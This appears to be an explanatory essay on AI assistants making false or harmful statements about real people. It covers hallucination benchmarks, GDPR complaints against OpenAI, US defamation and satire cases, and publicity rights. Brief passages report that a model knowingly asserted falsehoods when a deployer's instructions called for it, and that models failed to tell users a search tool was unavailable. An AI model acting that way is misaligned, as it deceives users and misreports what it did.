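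A false premise can be more persuasive to an AI model when it comes with a citation. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026) added made-up citations to false claims and found that error rates rose in all three models tested. Those models were small and are now old, so the size of the effect may not be the same in current ones. But GPT-4o-mini, the most reliable of the three, showed the largest increase, so a model with a low error rate can still be misled by made-up citations.

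### How often it happens

Developers mostly measure factual errors of all kinds together, so their results are only indirect evidence about errors concerning people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which newer models answered again in ChatGPT conversations where users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI counted how many of the new responses contained any error and how many repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the flagged ones. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually error-prone, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

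Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results on AA-Omniscience, a test that covers 41 topics and allows no web search. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and an abstention scores zero. Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.57 per question. If it never abstained, it got 78.5% of the questions right and 21.5% wrong. If it did abstain, the share it got wrong was lower.

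The same benchmark shows that knowing a lot and admitting ignorance are separate abilities. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5, a predecessor, ranked first for factual recall but 15th on a measure of how often a model admits it doesn't know instead of giving a wrong answer. For questions about Dr Haldane, the second ranking is more informative, because most models know almost nothing about her.

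The scientist study gives better evidence on fame. When at least one of the two candidates was in the top 1% by fame, the error rate of one GPT setting fell from 10.87% to 5.11%, and that of one DeepSeek setting from 38.36% to 27.80%. Error rates fell in all eight settings that gave the models only names. The models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, so they weren't favouring the more famous name. This suggests the risk is lower for the senator and her opponents than for two obscure people whom a model has to tell apart. The study compared different scientists rather than people who share a name, so it doesn't directly measure the risk to the two Haldanes.

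*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes a test of whether the models would defame private people. The developers tried to get the models to invent a lawsuit and to write partly wrong biographies that identified a real private person. The models refused in the vast majority of cases, and the remaining answers carried disclaimers or could not reasonably be tied to a real person. Results varied greatly by language and name, so a company that tests only in English with a handful of names could miss a serious problem. The refusals are reassuring for private people, but a model that also refused to discuss Obermark would serve his voters poorly.

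A 2025 result, now mainly of historical interest, shows why long answers are riskier. According to AIgazine, OpenAI found that 0.8% of the claims GPT-5.2 made while reasoning were wrong, yet 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. A response makes many claims, so if each independently had a 0.8% chance of being wrong, a biography with 20 claims would contain an error about 15% of the time.

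Even an error rate far below any of these would harm many people. An assistant that gives a million answers a day and makes one false accusation in every 10,000 answers would make 100 false accusations a day, or 36,500 a year. Testing it on a benchmark of a few thousand questions would probably not reveal any.

### What search and abstaining achieve

The murder story about Holmen disappeared after OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT, so search seems to have fixed his problem, at least in the main product. When Neowin asked the same question for its article *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*, ChatGPT mentioned people called Arve Holmen who owned businesses in Norway and said it wasn't sure whether they were the same person. That is close to an ideal answer about a private individual.

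But Google's AI Overviews use search too, and they still called MacIsaac a sex offender and accused a Munich publisher of fraud. Search prevents some inventions, but a model can still misread what it finds. The testing company Vectara measures how often models add unsupported claims when working from a supplied text. In 2025 GPT-5's rate was 1.4%, barely below the 1.49% of its predecessor GPT-4o, according to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*. That result is old, but this kind of error matters most for search-based answers.

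Search also fails sometimes, and the user needs to know when it has. OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally require search, made the search tool unavailable and counted how often the final message failed to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. If an assistant answers a patient's question about Dr Haldane's disciplinary record from memory without saying so, the patient may think it has just checked the register.

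Abstaining prevents errors, but it also reduces the number of correct answers. On questions in 12 languages, drawn from Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language, Claude Mythos Preview was wrong 12.1% of the time and unsure 55.2% of the time, leaving only about a third answered correctly. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, with nearly the same net score.

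How sure an assistant should be before answering depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *c* points, and abstaining scores zero. An assistant that is right with probability *p* should answer only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). AA-Omniscience sets *c* at 1, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. That threshold is tolerable for the date of a treaty, but too low for accusing a dentist of fraud. If a false accusation loses 99 points, the threshold rises to 99%.

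So an assistant needs to be much more confident before making an accusation than before making other claims, but it does not have to become more hesitant about everything. It can tell a user where Dr Haldane practises and which insurance she accepts, and abstain only on the malpractice claim.

### Before reporting an accusation

The assistant should first establish which person the user means. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that turns an expert's public work into instructions for AI agents, runs one web search and uses a model to check whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks from a list of candidates. If no user is present, the tool stops and requests a more specific instruction. An automated agent that screens job applicants or assembles a report overnight should also stop, because nobody is there to notice if it has merged information about two people.

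In hard cases, it is not enough to ask a model whether two records concern the same person. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport research, two Claude models each examined 372 pairs of similarly named authors. Even with the authors' paper titles, journals and shared co-authors, they agreed on only 157 pairs, and on 96 of those both answered "unsure". An accusation should have to pass a stricter test: at least two details besides the name, such as profession and town, should match the source, and nothing should conflict. If a court report gives the defendant's age as 34 and Dr Haldane graduated in 1998, the assistant has the wrong person.

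Next, the assistant needs a source for any claim of crime or misconduct, and it should open that source instead of relying on a search snippet. The page has to contain the accusation, and the accusation has to be about this person. None of the pages behind Google's summary of the Munich publisher contained the accusations. The assistant should also check the person's role in the story, since a page about a bribery trial may name the defendant, the whistleblower and the judge in the same paragraph.

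The requirement makes it harder for people to criticise the powerful, because a true allegation often starts with one person and no documents. The assistant can still report a single on-the-record allegation against an official like the senator if it says who made it. It should not require a conviction before it mentions a scandal.

The answer should use the right word for the stage a case has reached:

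| Stage | What has happened | What the answer should add |
|---|---|---|
| Accused | Someone has made an allegation | Who made it, and the person's reply |
| Under investigation | An authority is examining the matter | Which authority, and whether it has reached a finding |
| Sued | Someone has filed a civil claim | Who is suing, over what, and where the case stands |
| Arrested | Police have detained the person | Whether prosecutors have brought charges |
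| Charged | Prosecutors have made a formal accusation | The charge, the plea and the next step |
| Convicted | A court has found the person guilty or accepted a guilty plea | The offence, the date and any appeal |
| Acquitted, or conviction overturned | A court has cleared the person or cancelled the conviction | The outcome, in the same sentence as the charge |

A few mistakes about legal cases are especially easy to make. A civil court finds a defendant liable, not guilty. A settlement usually isn't an admission of wrongdoing. A criminal charge that prosecutors have dropped is no longer pending, even if every article the assistant found says it is.

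That last mistake is common because an arrest usually gets more coverage than a later acquittal. After finding an accusation, the assistant should search again for the outcome. If it finds none, it should give the date of the latest report. For the senator, a good answer might be: "Two newspapers reported in March that the Senate ethics committee was examining Senator Haldane's dealings with a road contractor. She denies wrongdoing. I found no report of a finding as of December 5."

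When the assistant finds nothing reliable, it should say so plainly and without insinuation. If the patient asks why Dr Haldane lost her licence, the assistant can reply that it found no report that she did, and that the dental board's public register would settle the question. It shouldn't say that she "has not been cleared", because that suggests she was accused of something. It also shouldn't say that her record is clean unless it has seen the register, because a failed search doesn't prove that nothing happened.

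These rules should hold even when the company deploying the assistant instructs it otherwise. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when the deploying company's instructions called for it and the model judged the harm to be low. The examples were conspiracy theories about the moon landing and the pyramids. A developer should not let the model decide whether a false claim about a named person is harmless enough to make.

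### Handling a complaint

Holmen wrote to OpenAI about the murder story and, according to noyb, got a standard reply that did not address his case. A useful complaint form would have had fields for the exact false statement, the product, the date, the language, a link to the chat, and enough detail to tell him apart from anyone else with his name.

The company should not have required him to prove that he had never killed anyone, because people can rarely document that something did not happen. If the company compares the answer with its sources, as the Munich court suggested, and finds no reliable support for the accusation, that is reason enough to correct the answer. The complainant should have to produce evidence only when a reliable source supports the accusation.

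The next step is to reproduce the error. A model's answers vary, so one reply without the error proves little. Staff should repeat the original question many times, rephrase it, and test it with search on and off in each current model and in the languages the complainant's neighbours speak. The results show how common the false claim is and suggest where it comes from. If it appears only when search is on, the source is probably a web page, whereas if it appears only when search is off, the model itself is probably generating it.

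Engineers can then make a claim-level correction in several places:

- **An instruction.** The company supplies the model with a short note whenever a question concerns this person. It takes minutes to add, but the wording needs care. A note saying "Dr Haldane did not commit malpractice" may lead the assistant to volunteer the denial to patients who had never heard the accusation. "The dental board lists no action against Dr Haldane as of December 1" is safer, with an instruction to use it only if someone asks.
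- **A filter on the answer.** A second model checks each draft about this person for the false claim, however it is worded, and sends the draft back for revision if it finds it. This is more reliable than an instruction because it checks what the assistant actually wrote. It needs a review date, since a claim that is false today could become true.
- **A fix at the source.** If a web page caused the error, the company can stop using that page for this question and tell its publisher. This also helps users of other assistants, but it does nothing about a claim that no page contains.
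- **Retraining.** This changes the model itself, so it works in every product that uses the model. It is slow, and nobody would retrain a large model over one dentist. It makes more sense to collect many such complaints and train the next model to abstain when it knows little about a person.

Lukasz Olejnik, a privacy researcher, proposed a filter of this kind in 2023, a module that would verify and correct personal data in ChatGPT's output. In a complaint in Poland that year, he asked OpenAI to correct errors in a biography that ChatGPT had written of him. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI first blocked requests that mentioned him, which he hadn't asked for, and then said it could not correct the errors. Companies now routinely use one model to check another, so his proposal, which was demanding in 2023, has become a modest request.

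After the correction, staff should rerun the same tests and avoid reading too much into a clean result. Dr Haldane's malpractice story appeared in 20 of 60 test answers before the fix. If it appears in none of 60 afterwards, the true rate could still be as high as 5%, because a test of that size has about a 5% chance of missing a claim that appears in one answer in 20. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 clean answers, a number an automated test can easily cover.

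The company should keep those questions and run them before every model update, because a new model may lose the correction or invent the claim again. OpenAI's test of flagged conversations does something similar on a large scale. In that test, GPT-6 Astra was much less likely to repeat an error. That is encouraging, but it is an average, and Dr Haldane needs to know about the error concerning her. The company should tell her which products it has corrected and when it last checked them. It should also deal with any copies of the claim it still hosts. According to noyb, the conversation containing the murder story remained after ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story.

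### Accuracy and correction under the GDPR

European law makes some of these good practices legal duties. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, requires organisations that handle personal data to keep it accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. People can ask an organisation to give them a copy of their data, to correct it and, with exceptions such as freedom of expression, to erase it. Unlike defamation claimants, they don't have to show that an error harmed their reputation, so they can ask for even a wrong birthday to be corrected.

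A wrong birthday was the subject of noyb's first complaint against OpenAI, filed in Austria in April 2024 on behalf of Schrems. The complaint objected that OpenAI had not corrected the date and, Fortune reports, had not disclosed where it came from. According to datenschutz notizen, Schrems received only his account information when he asked for his data, so he could not trace the error himself.

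The Austrian authority tried to broker a settlement, then decided that it was not solely responsible for the case. According to noyb's log of the proceedings, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the case to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The case was still pending late that year, and the log shows no decision.

Holmen's complaint followed in March 2025. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the murder story and fine-tune its model to produce accurate results about him, to restrict the use of his data in the meantime, and to impose a fine. Under the GDPR, a company with its main European establishment in one country mostly answers to that country's regulator. noyb tried to keep the case in Norway by arguing that OpenAI's small Dublin office, staffed mainly for sales, made no real decisions about ChatGPT. The Irish commission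 had nevertheless become the lead authority by the end of June 2025, and noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending in about November 2026.

The case that OpenAI breached its duty of accuracy is stronger if it is based on how the company responded when Holmen reported the error. He had identified a specific and very serious falsehood about himself, and a standard reply was not a reasonable step towards correcting it. The complaint instead relies on the output being false. That alone does not establish a breach, because the duty to correct errors requires reasonable steps, and even a careful company's model will sometimes be wrong.

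Lawyers also disagree about whether the GDPR covers invented statements. Jansen and Meyerdierks argue in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) that it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. By that test, the GDPR clearly covers Holmen's case, because ChatGPT gave his full name and home town in reply to a plain question and nothing suggested a story. The answer would probably be different if a user had asked for a crime novel with a villain called Arve Holmen.

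Erasure is harder to apply than correction because there is probably no stored sentence to delete. The model produced the false claim that Holmen killed his sons from patterns spread across its parameters. A regulator would do better to order the company to stop the assistant from making the claim, and let the company choose between a filter, an instruction and retraining. OpenAI said in 2024 that it could only block prompts, but that was a poor excuse even then, since a filter can check the answer instead of the question.

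Ireland's Data Protection Commission has given companies little guidance on accuracy. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which covers the Commission's supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, has sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy. The Commission's decisions on Schrems and Holmen may therefore be the first detailed account of what an assistant's maker has to do about a false statement.

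## Opinion, satire and fiction about real people

An assistant needs a source before it accuses Senator Haldane of taking a bribe, but it can write a limerick comparing her speeches to a hurricane without one. Defamation covers only false statements of fact, so American judges have had to decide when an opinion, joke or story contains one. They ask how a reasonable reader would understand the words in context. This test is mostly good for assistants too, but it assumes that the reader has the context, and people who see only a screenshot often don't.

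### Opinions that imply facts

In 1974 a wrestling meet at an Ohio high school turned into a brawl, and four visiting wrestlers went to hospital. The state's athletic association censured the home team's coach, Michael Milkovich, and put his team on probation. Parents and wrestlers challenged the team's penalty in court, where Milkovich testified, and won. The next day a sports columnist who had watched the meet wrote that anyone there "knows in his heart" that Milkovich and the school superintendent had lied under oath.

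Milkovich sued for libel, and the newspaper answered that the column was opinion. Ohio's highest court accepted that argument in a separate suit by the superintendent, partly because readers expect exaggeration on a sports page. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected it in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990). Someone who says "In my opinion Jones is a liar" implies that they know facts showing that Jones lied, and the sentence can hurt him as much as a flat accusation. The charge against Milkovich could also be proved true or false by comparing what he had told the association with what he later told the court. The justices didn't decide whether he had lied, but they let his suit continue after nearly 15 years of litigation.

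The law still protects opinions that imply no provable fact. In the Court's example, a critic may say that a mayor shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin, because no evidence could prove the critic wrong. An opinion is also safer when the speaker gives the reasons for it. The D.C. Circuit's *Farah v. Esquire Magazine* (2013) gives the example of someone who calls Jones a liar for cheating on his taxes. If Jones has recently been convicted of tax evasion, readers can judge for themselves whether the insult is fair.

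An assistant therefore can't make an unsupported accusation safe by adding "arguably", "many feel" or "in my view". Suppose public records show that Senator Haldane voted for three road bills, and that a contractor who profited from them gave money to her campaign. If a user wants an opinion piece calling her corrupt, the assistant can write one that sets out the votes and donations and then calls them corrupt. Readers can then judge for themselves whether the word is fair. "I believe she took a bribe" gives them no facts to judge and suggests that the writer knows something more. The stated facts also have to be reasonably complete, because the justices warned in *Milkovich* that an opinion based on incomplete facts can still imply a false statement of fact. If the senator also voted against the contractor's two largest projects, leaving those votes out would be misleading.

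### Heated language

Charles Bresler, a property developer and Maryland state legislator, wanted the city of Greenbelt to allow denser housing on some of his land. The city wanted another piece of his land for a high school, and he used each negotiation as leverage in the other. Residents at council meetings called this "blackmail". The local weekly printed the word in its coverage, once as a subheading, and a jury awarded Bresler $17,500 because the paper knew he had not committed the crime of blackmail.

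In *Greenbelt Cooperative Publishing Assn., Inc. v. Bresler* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out a developer's libel award against a newspaper that had reported residents calling his negotiating position "blackmail". The articles had described his offer accurately and fully, so "even the most careless reader" would have understood that the residents were attacking a legal but unreasonable bargaining position. An assistant should read users' drafts the same way. If a speech about road tolls accuses a senator of "highway robbery", the assistant doesn't need to question the phrase or add a note that the senator has no robbery convictions.

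The justices said that it would be "a different case" if the paper had reported the word "blackmail" without its context. This limit on the ruling matters for assistants because summarising consists largely of removing context. An assistant asked for one sentence on the meeting might write that residents accused a legislator of blackmail, which readers would take as a report of a crime. "Residents called his offer to trade the school site for zoning 'blackmail'" is only a few words longer and keeps the meaning.

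### Why Falwell lost

In its November 1983 issue, Hustler magazine imitated a series of Campari advertisements in which celebrities talked about their "first time" tasting the drink. Hustler's version, printed on the inside front cover, was an invented interview in which Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister and political commentator, described his first time as drunken incest with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom read "ad parody -- not to be taken seriously". According to Famous Trials, Hustler's lawyers insisted on that line.

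Falwell sued for libel and for intentional infliction of emotional distress, a claim over outrageous conduct that causes serious suffering. The jury rejected the libel claim, finding that nobody could reasonably understand the parody as describing real events. But it awarded him $200,000 for distress, and an appeals court upheld the award. The appeals court held that the distress claim depended on whether publishing the parody was outrageous enough, not on whether the parody stated a fact.

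The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). The justices reasoned that political cartoonists generally mean to wound, and have done so since one of them drew George Washington as an ass. They thought Hustler's parody was far inferior to traditional political cartoons and said that public debate would lose little without it. But they doubted that anyone could write a rule to distinguish it from those cartoons, and a test of "outrageousness" would let jurors punish a speaker because they disliked the joke or its politics. They held that a public figure can't recover damages for distress over such a piece unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. Falwell therefore couldn't recover, since the jury had already found that the parody made no believable claim about him.

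A policy that tells an assistant to decline "offensive" or "disrespectful" jokes about politicians has the same flaw as the outrageousness test that Falwell's jury applied. Human reviewers will tend to find jokes about their own side more offensive, and a model trained on their ratings will tend to reproduce that bias. A company can check for this by asking the assistant for the same joke about politicians of different parties. If it writes one and lectures the user about the other, the policy is favoring one side.

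### When readers believe the joke

In 1999 a Texas judge, Darlene Whitten, ordered a 13-year-old detained after he wrote a violent Halloween story for a school assignment. He spent five days in custody. The Dallas Observer, an alternative weekly, responded with an invented news article about police arresting a six-year-old during story time for her book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. In the article, Whitten called the report "reason enough for panic and overreaction", and officials put the girl in ankle shackles after reviewing her disciplinary record, which included spraying a boy with pineapple juice. The article also quoted the district attorney, Bruce Isaacks, as saying he had considered trying her as an adult, "but even in Texas there are some limits".

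Whitten and Isaacks sued over the story, which had run under the heading "News" with no label identifying it as satire. Some readers had believed it, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reports that a radio host and a university newspaper had too. A Texas appeals court thought a reasonable reader could have taken the story as true, but the Texas Supreme Court disagreed in *New Times, Inc. v. Isaacks* (2004).

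The judges said that the reasonable reader "is no dullard" and can tell satire from sincerity. Courts ask what a sensible person who read the whole piece would conclude from it and its setting, not how many people were actually fooled. Here the setting included the newspaper's reputation for irreverence and a controversy that had made international news. A disclaimer would have helped, but it is only one of the signals a reader can use.

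The court also had to adapt the actual-malice test. A satirist always knows that the literal words are false, so applying the test literally would find actual malice in every satire about an official. The Texas Supreme Court asked instead whether the publisher knew that readers could reasonably take the piece as fact, or recklessly disregarded that possibility. The Observer's staff had discussed whether to fool readers with a prank and decided to let them in on the joke. They picked a six-year-old because the authorities can't detain a child that young.

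*Farah* illustrates a similar point. In May 2011 Jerome Corsi published a book arguing that Barack Obama was ineligible to be president, three weeks after Obama had released his full birth certificate. The next day Esquire's politics blog ran a story saying that the publisher, Joseph Farah, was destroying all 200,000 copies and offering refunds. About 90 minutes later Esquire added a note that the story was satire, "for those who didn't figure it out yet". Farah and Corsi sued for more than $100 million.

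They lost because, in the D.C. Circuit's view, regular readers of the blog knew that it printed satire and that Farah would never give up the book. The court asked what a reasonable reader would think "after time for reflection", since satire often works by fooling people briefly. *The Risks of Defamation on Blogs, Twitter, and Facebook* (Justia's Verdict, 2013) points out that the reasonable reader is not the same as the average reader, who may not be reasonable.

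This is a sensible limit on lawsuits. If courts judged satire by how the most credulous reader understood it, nobody could publish it safely, and Whitten could have punished a newspaper for mocking her treatment of a child. But the limit is too forgiving as a norm for an assistant. Farah and Corsi alleged that bookshops had pulled the book and customers had demanded refunds. If so, the harm came from real readers who hadn't stopped to think. An assistant can usually reduce that confusion harmlessly before publication, so it should consider hurried readers as well as reasonable ones.

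### Fiction and docudrama

Olivia de Havilland sued the television network FX over *Feud: Bette and Joan*, a drama series about the rivalry between Bette Davis and Joan Crawford. Catherine Zeta-Jones played de Havilland for less than 17 of its 392 minutes. The writers invented an interview at the 1978 Academy Awards and had her character call her sister a "bitch", when the real de Havilland's phrase was "Dragon Lady". She sued for the use of her identity without permission and for false light, arguing that the series made her look like a vulgar gossip.

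In *De Havilland v. FX Networks, LLC* (2018), the California Court of Appeal dismissed all of de Havilland's claims. On false light, the judges doubted that viewers take a docudrama as entirely factual, because people know that its writers invent dialogue. They added that even a viewer who believed every scene would have seen a wise and witty woman, and that giving an interview isn't shameful. They thought "bitch" close enough in meaning to "Dragon Lady" to be substantially true. They also held that a writer doesn't act with actual malice merely by writing fiction, which is untrue by definition. De Havilland had to show that FX meant to give a damaging false impression of her or recklessly ignored the risk.

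Her lawyers asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case. Their *Petition for Writ* (2018) argued that the ruling gave absolute protection to knowing falsehoods about a living person in a docudrama. This overstates the ruling, because the California Court of Appeal left room for a claim where the writers intend viewers to believe something damaging. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The decision strongly supports letting an assistant write a scene in which Senator Haldane argues with her chief of staff about a vote. It gives much weaker support for a realistic scene in which she hides a bag of cash, because the judges relied heavily on how flattering FX's portrait was. Presenting a story as fiction also matters less than one might expect. In *Pring v. Penthouse*, a 1980s case that the Texas court followed, a magazine story described a Miss Wyoming performing sexual acts on stage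 at the Miss America pageant. The real contestant lost because the events were physically impossible, not because the magazine had presented them as fiction.

### Insults that nobody believes

German courts can forbid an insult even when no one would take it as fact. In March 2016 the comedian Jan Böhmermann read a poem about Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey's president, on German public television. He introduced it as an example of what the law did not allow. The poem attributed a list of sexual perversions to Erdoğan and insulted him in other ways.

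Prosecutors investigated Böhmermann under an old law against insulting foreign heads of state. They dropped the case that October, and parliament later repealed the law. Erdoğan had more success in the civil courts. In 2017 Hamburg's regional court barred Böhmermann from repeating 18 of the poem's 24 lines, but allowed the rest, including those about Erdoğan's repression of minorities. An appeals court upheld the ban, and in 2022 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear Böhmermann's complaint.

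German law protects a person's honour as well as their reputation, and judges weigh both against freedom of expression and of art. Politicians must tolerate harsh criticism of what they do, but the Hamburg judges thought the sexual lines in Böhmermann's poem went beyond such criticism. They banned those lines even though he had framed the poem as a demonstration of the law's limits. Falwell would probably have won a similar case in Germany.

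The Hamburg distinction is a poor general rule for an assistant, though it has some appeal because voters learn something from a line about persecuting minorities and nothing from a line about goats. It let a foreign president have a comedian's poem cut line by line, and an assistant that used it everywhere would apply German limits to American jokes. A company may have to follow such an order in Germany. Elsewhere it can reasonably have its assistant decline to write sexual humiliation of any real person, a narrow rule that is easy to apply to all parties alike. The assistant can still be as rude as the user likes about a politician's record, vanity or speeches.

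### Exaggeration, labels and lost context

An assistant can adapt the reasonable-reader test by imagining a reader who sees only the headline and the first two sentences. If that reader would take the piece as a factual report, and if people believing it would damage the person it describes, the assistant should change the piece. Few requests meet both conditions. A limerick, a roast or a mock campaign song is plainly not a report, and a fake news story about a senator adopting a dog would not damage the senator even if readers believed it.

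When both conditions are met, exaggeration is usually the best remedy. It should appear early, because people who read only the headline will miss a detail like the Observer's pineapple juice. It should also apply to the damaging claim itself, because adding a talking horse to a story about a believable bribe still leaves some readers wondering whether the bribe happened.

Satire that depends on a straight face needs a label. The objection that labels spoil satire has a lot of merit, because the reader is supposed to believe the piece at first and then catch on. When the Observer's columnist had to explain the joke about the six-year-old, he complained that only losers explain jokes. Jonathan Swift would have ruined his 1729 proposal to sell and slaughter the children of the Irish poor if he had headed it "Satire", although many readers misunderstood it without the label.

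Swift's readers had the whole pamphlet, and Esquire's regular readers knew the blog, but text from an assistant has no masthead, reputation for jokes or regular readers. The user may paste it into a group chat, and someone there may copy only the headline into another chat. Printed satire could lose its context too. Benjamin Franklin's invented speech by an unwed mother on trial, which the *Farah* opinion mentions, circulated widely in England and America as real news. Spoken pieces have the same problem, because a ten-second clip from the middle of a monologue leaves out the warning at the start.

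The case for labels outweighs the case against them only for realistic news stories and similar formats, such as court documents, press releases and leaked emails. Requiring a label on every comic poem would annoy users and protect no one. A label can also be funny, such as an absurd newspaper name or byline, if it sits next to the headline, where a screenshot will include it. Small print like Hustler's would be the part most likely to be cropped out.

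Another reason to prefer exaggeration is that a user can delete a label more easily than a joke that runs through every sentence. This is also why a label should not make it acceptable to write a realistic story that accuses a real person of a serious crime. If the word "satire" is the only sign that the senator didn't take the bribe, the assistant has written a false accusation that a user can pass off as true by deleting that word.

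### Ridicule of private people

*Falwell* covers only public officials and public figures, so a private person can still try to sue over the distress a cruel joke causes. The claim is hard to win because the conduct has to be outrageous and the suffering serious. Defamation law rarely helps either, because name-calling is not a statement of fact. In practice, private people in the United States have no legal remedy for most mockery.

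An assistant should protect private people from ridicule more than it protects politicians. The main reason for tolerating cruelty towards a senator is that ridicule helps voters challenge the powerful, which doesn't apply to a dentist. A comic song about the senator would appear online among thousands of news stories, but one about the dentist could be the first thing her new patients find. Someone with a grudge could also use an assistant to write 50 such songs in a few minutes.

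Protecting private people too strictly would block writing that is mostly harmless or useful, such as jokes about friends, rude verses for leaving parties and complaints about landlords. A private person may also deserve criticism for how they do their job. The extra protection should depend on what the piece mocks and what the user plans to do with it, not on how sharp it is. An assistant can help with affectionate teasing and honest complaints about someone's work. It should decline to mock a private person's body, illness or family for strangers to read, or to help with a campaign against them, such as a new insulting verse to post under each of their photographs.

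### Four requests

**A roast of the senator.** A user wants five minutes of jokes about Senator Haldane for a party dinner. The assistant should write them and not soften them with compliments. "Senator Haldane has never met a microphone she didn't adopt" needs no source, but a joke about how many votes she has missed does, because the audience will assume the number is real. The assistant can also joke about the ethics committee's inquiry, since newspapers have reported it: "The senator says she has nothing to hide, and the committee has asked the contractor to stop paving over it." A line that names a sum and a date for a bribe would be an accusation, even if it were told as a joke.

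**A fake news report of the senator's arrest.** The user asks for something that "looks totally real". A sober report that federal agents had arrested her over $40,000 in payments would fool many people, especially since the inquiry is real. The assistant should decline that version, labelled or not, and offer a sillier one on the same subject. "Senator Haldane Arrested for Filling Pothole Without Contractor Present" is funny, but a phone may shorten it to "Senator Haldane Arrested". "Pothole Presses Charges Against Senator Haldane" is still clearly a joke when cut short, and the first paragraph can quote the pothole's lawyer. If the user wants a realistic article to teach students how to spot false news, an invented senator would work just as well.

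**A short story with the candidate as villain.** In the user's story, Glenn Obermark steals from the school band's instrument fund. Viewers of *Feud* could compare it with decades of coverage of de Havilland, but Obermark's neighbours have only two newspaper stories to go on, and they might believe the theft because it is plausible in a small town. The assistant can keep his name and make the villainy impossible, perhaps by having him train the garden gnomes in his shop to seize the school board. Or it can keep the theft and give it to an invented character who differs from Obermark in more than name. A florist running for county treasurer in another state would be safe, but readers would still recognise Obermark in a hardware dealer called Glen Overmark who is running for the same school board. The jury in the *Pring* case decided that the magazine's "Charlene" was the real contestant, although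 that wasn't her name.

**A mocking song about the dentist.** If the user wants the song for Dr Haldane's fiftieth birthday, the assistant can joke in rhyme about her terrible puns and her habit of asking questions while her hands are in people's mouths. If the user is a patient who waited two hours, it can write a sarcastic song about the wait, the old magazines and the bill. It shouldn't add that she drills healthy teeth, since a song can spread that claim as well as a review can. If the user says the song is meant to make her cry and will go on her practice's page every morning, the assistant should refuse. If she has done something wrong, it could offer to help write a complaint to the dental board instead.

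## Using a person's face, voice or name

A user who wants a mocking song about Dr Haldane could also ask an assistant to sing it in her voice, over a video of her face. In the United States, if the lyrics contain nothing false about her, she would probably have to rely on the right of publicity. Judges developed this right mainly to deal with advertisements, and legislators are now extending it to digital replicas, realistic computer-generated imitations of a real person's face or voice.

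### What a publicity claim requires

A claimant in California has to show that the defendant used their identity without consent, gained some advantage from it and caused them an injury. A separate California statute covers anyone who knowingly uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on goods or in advertising, and sets minimum damages of $750. The minimum helps people like Dr Haldane, whose endorsement has little market value. Most states that recognise a right of publicity give it to everyone, famous or not.

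A company can be sued for using only a person's name. In March 2026 the journalist Julia Angwin sued the company behind Grammarly over "Expert Review", a feature that presented AI editing suggestions under the names of real writers who had not agreed to it. The company withdrew the feature. Asking an assistant to edit a paragraph the way a certain journalist would is different, because nobody is using her name to sell anything. A company can allow such requests while keeping real people's names out of its menus and advertisements unless those people agree.

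The U.S. Supreme Court has ruled on the right of publicity only once. In 1972 Hugo Zacchini, a human cannonball, asked a reporter at an Ohio county fair not to film his 15-second act. The reporter came back the next day and filmed it anyway, and his station showed the whole act on the late news. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.* (1977), five of the nine justices held that the First Amendment did not excuse the station from paying. They reasoned that people who can watch the entire act at home have less reason to buy a ticket, and that performers, like inventors and authors, need a reward for their work. The station could still have reported on the act and used Zacchini's name and picture.

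In Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard (1977), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect a television station that broadcast a human cannonball's entire act without his consent, though the station was free to report on the act. An assistant that describes a comedian's show is in the same safe position as a station that only reports on the act. An assistant that generates an hour of new material in the comedian's voice is closer to broadcasting the act. In 2024 a podcast released an hour-long special imitating George Carlin, who had died in 2008. His estate sued, and the podcasters agreed to take the special down.

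### Imitated voices

In 1985 Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial, but her manager refused. The agency hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. Ford had permission to use the song. The California statute did not apply because the voice in the commercial was the backing singer's, but in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988) a federal appeals court let Midler sue under judge-made law. The court held that advertisers may not deliberately imitate a well-known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

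A company can therefore infringe the right without copying a recording. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice called Sky after the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had declined to voice the product, complained that it sounded like her. OpenAI said that another actress had recorded Sky in her own natural voice. If so, OpenAI had a reasonable defence, because *Midler* depended on deliberate imitation and an actress is entitled to sound like herself. But Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had marked the launch by posting the word "her", the title of a film in which Johansson plays an AI, and a jury might have taken the post as evidence that the imitation was deliberate.

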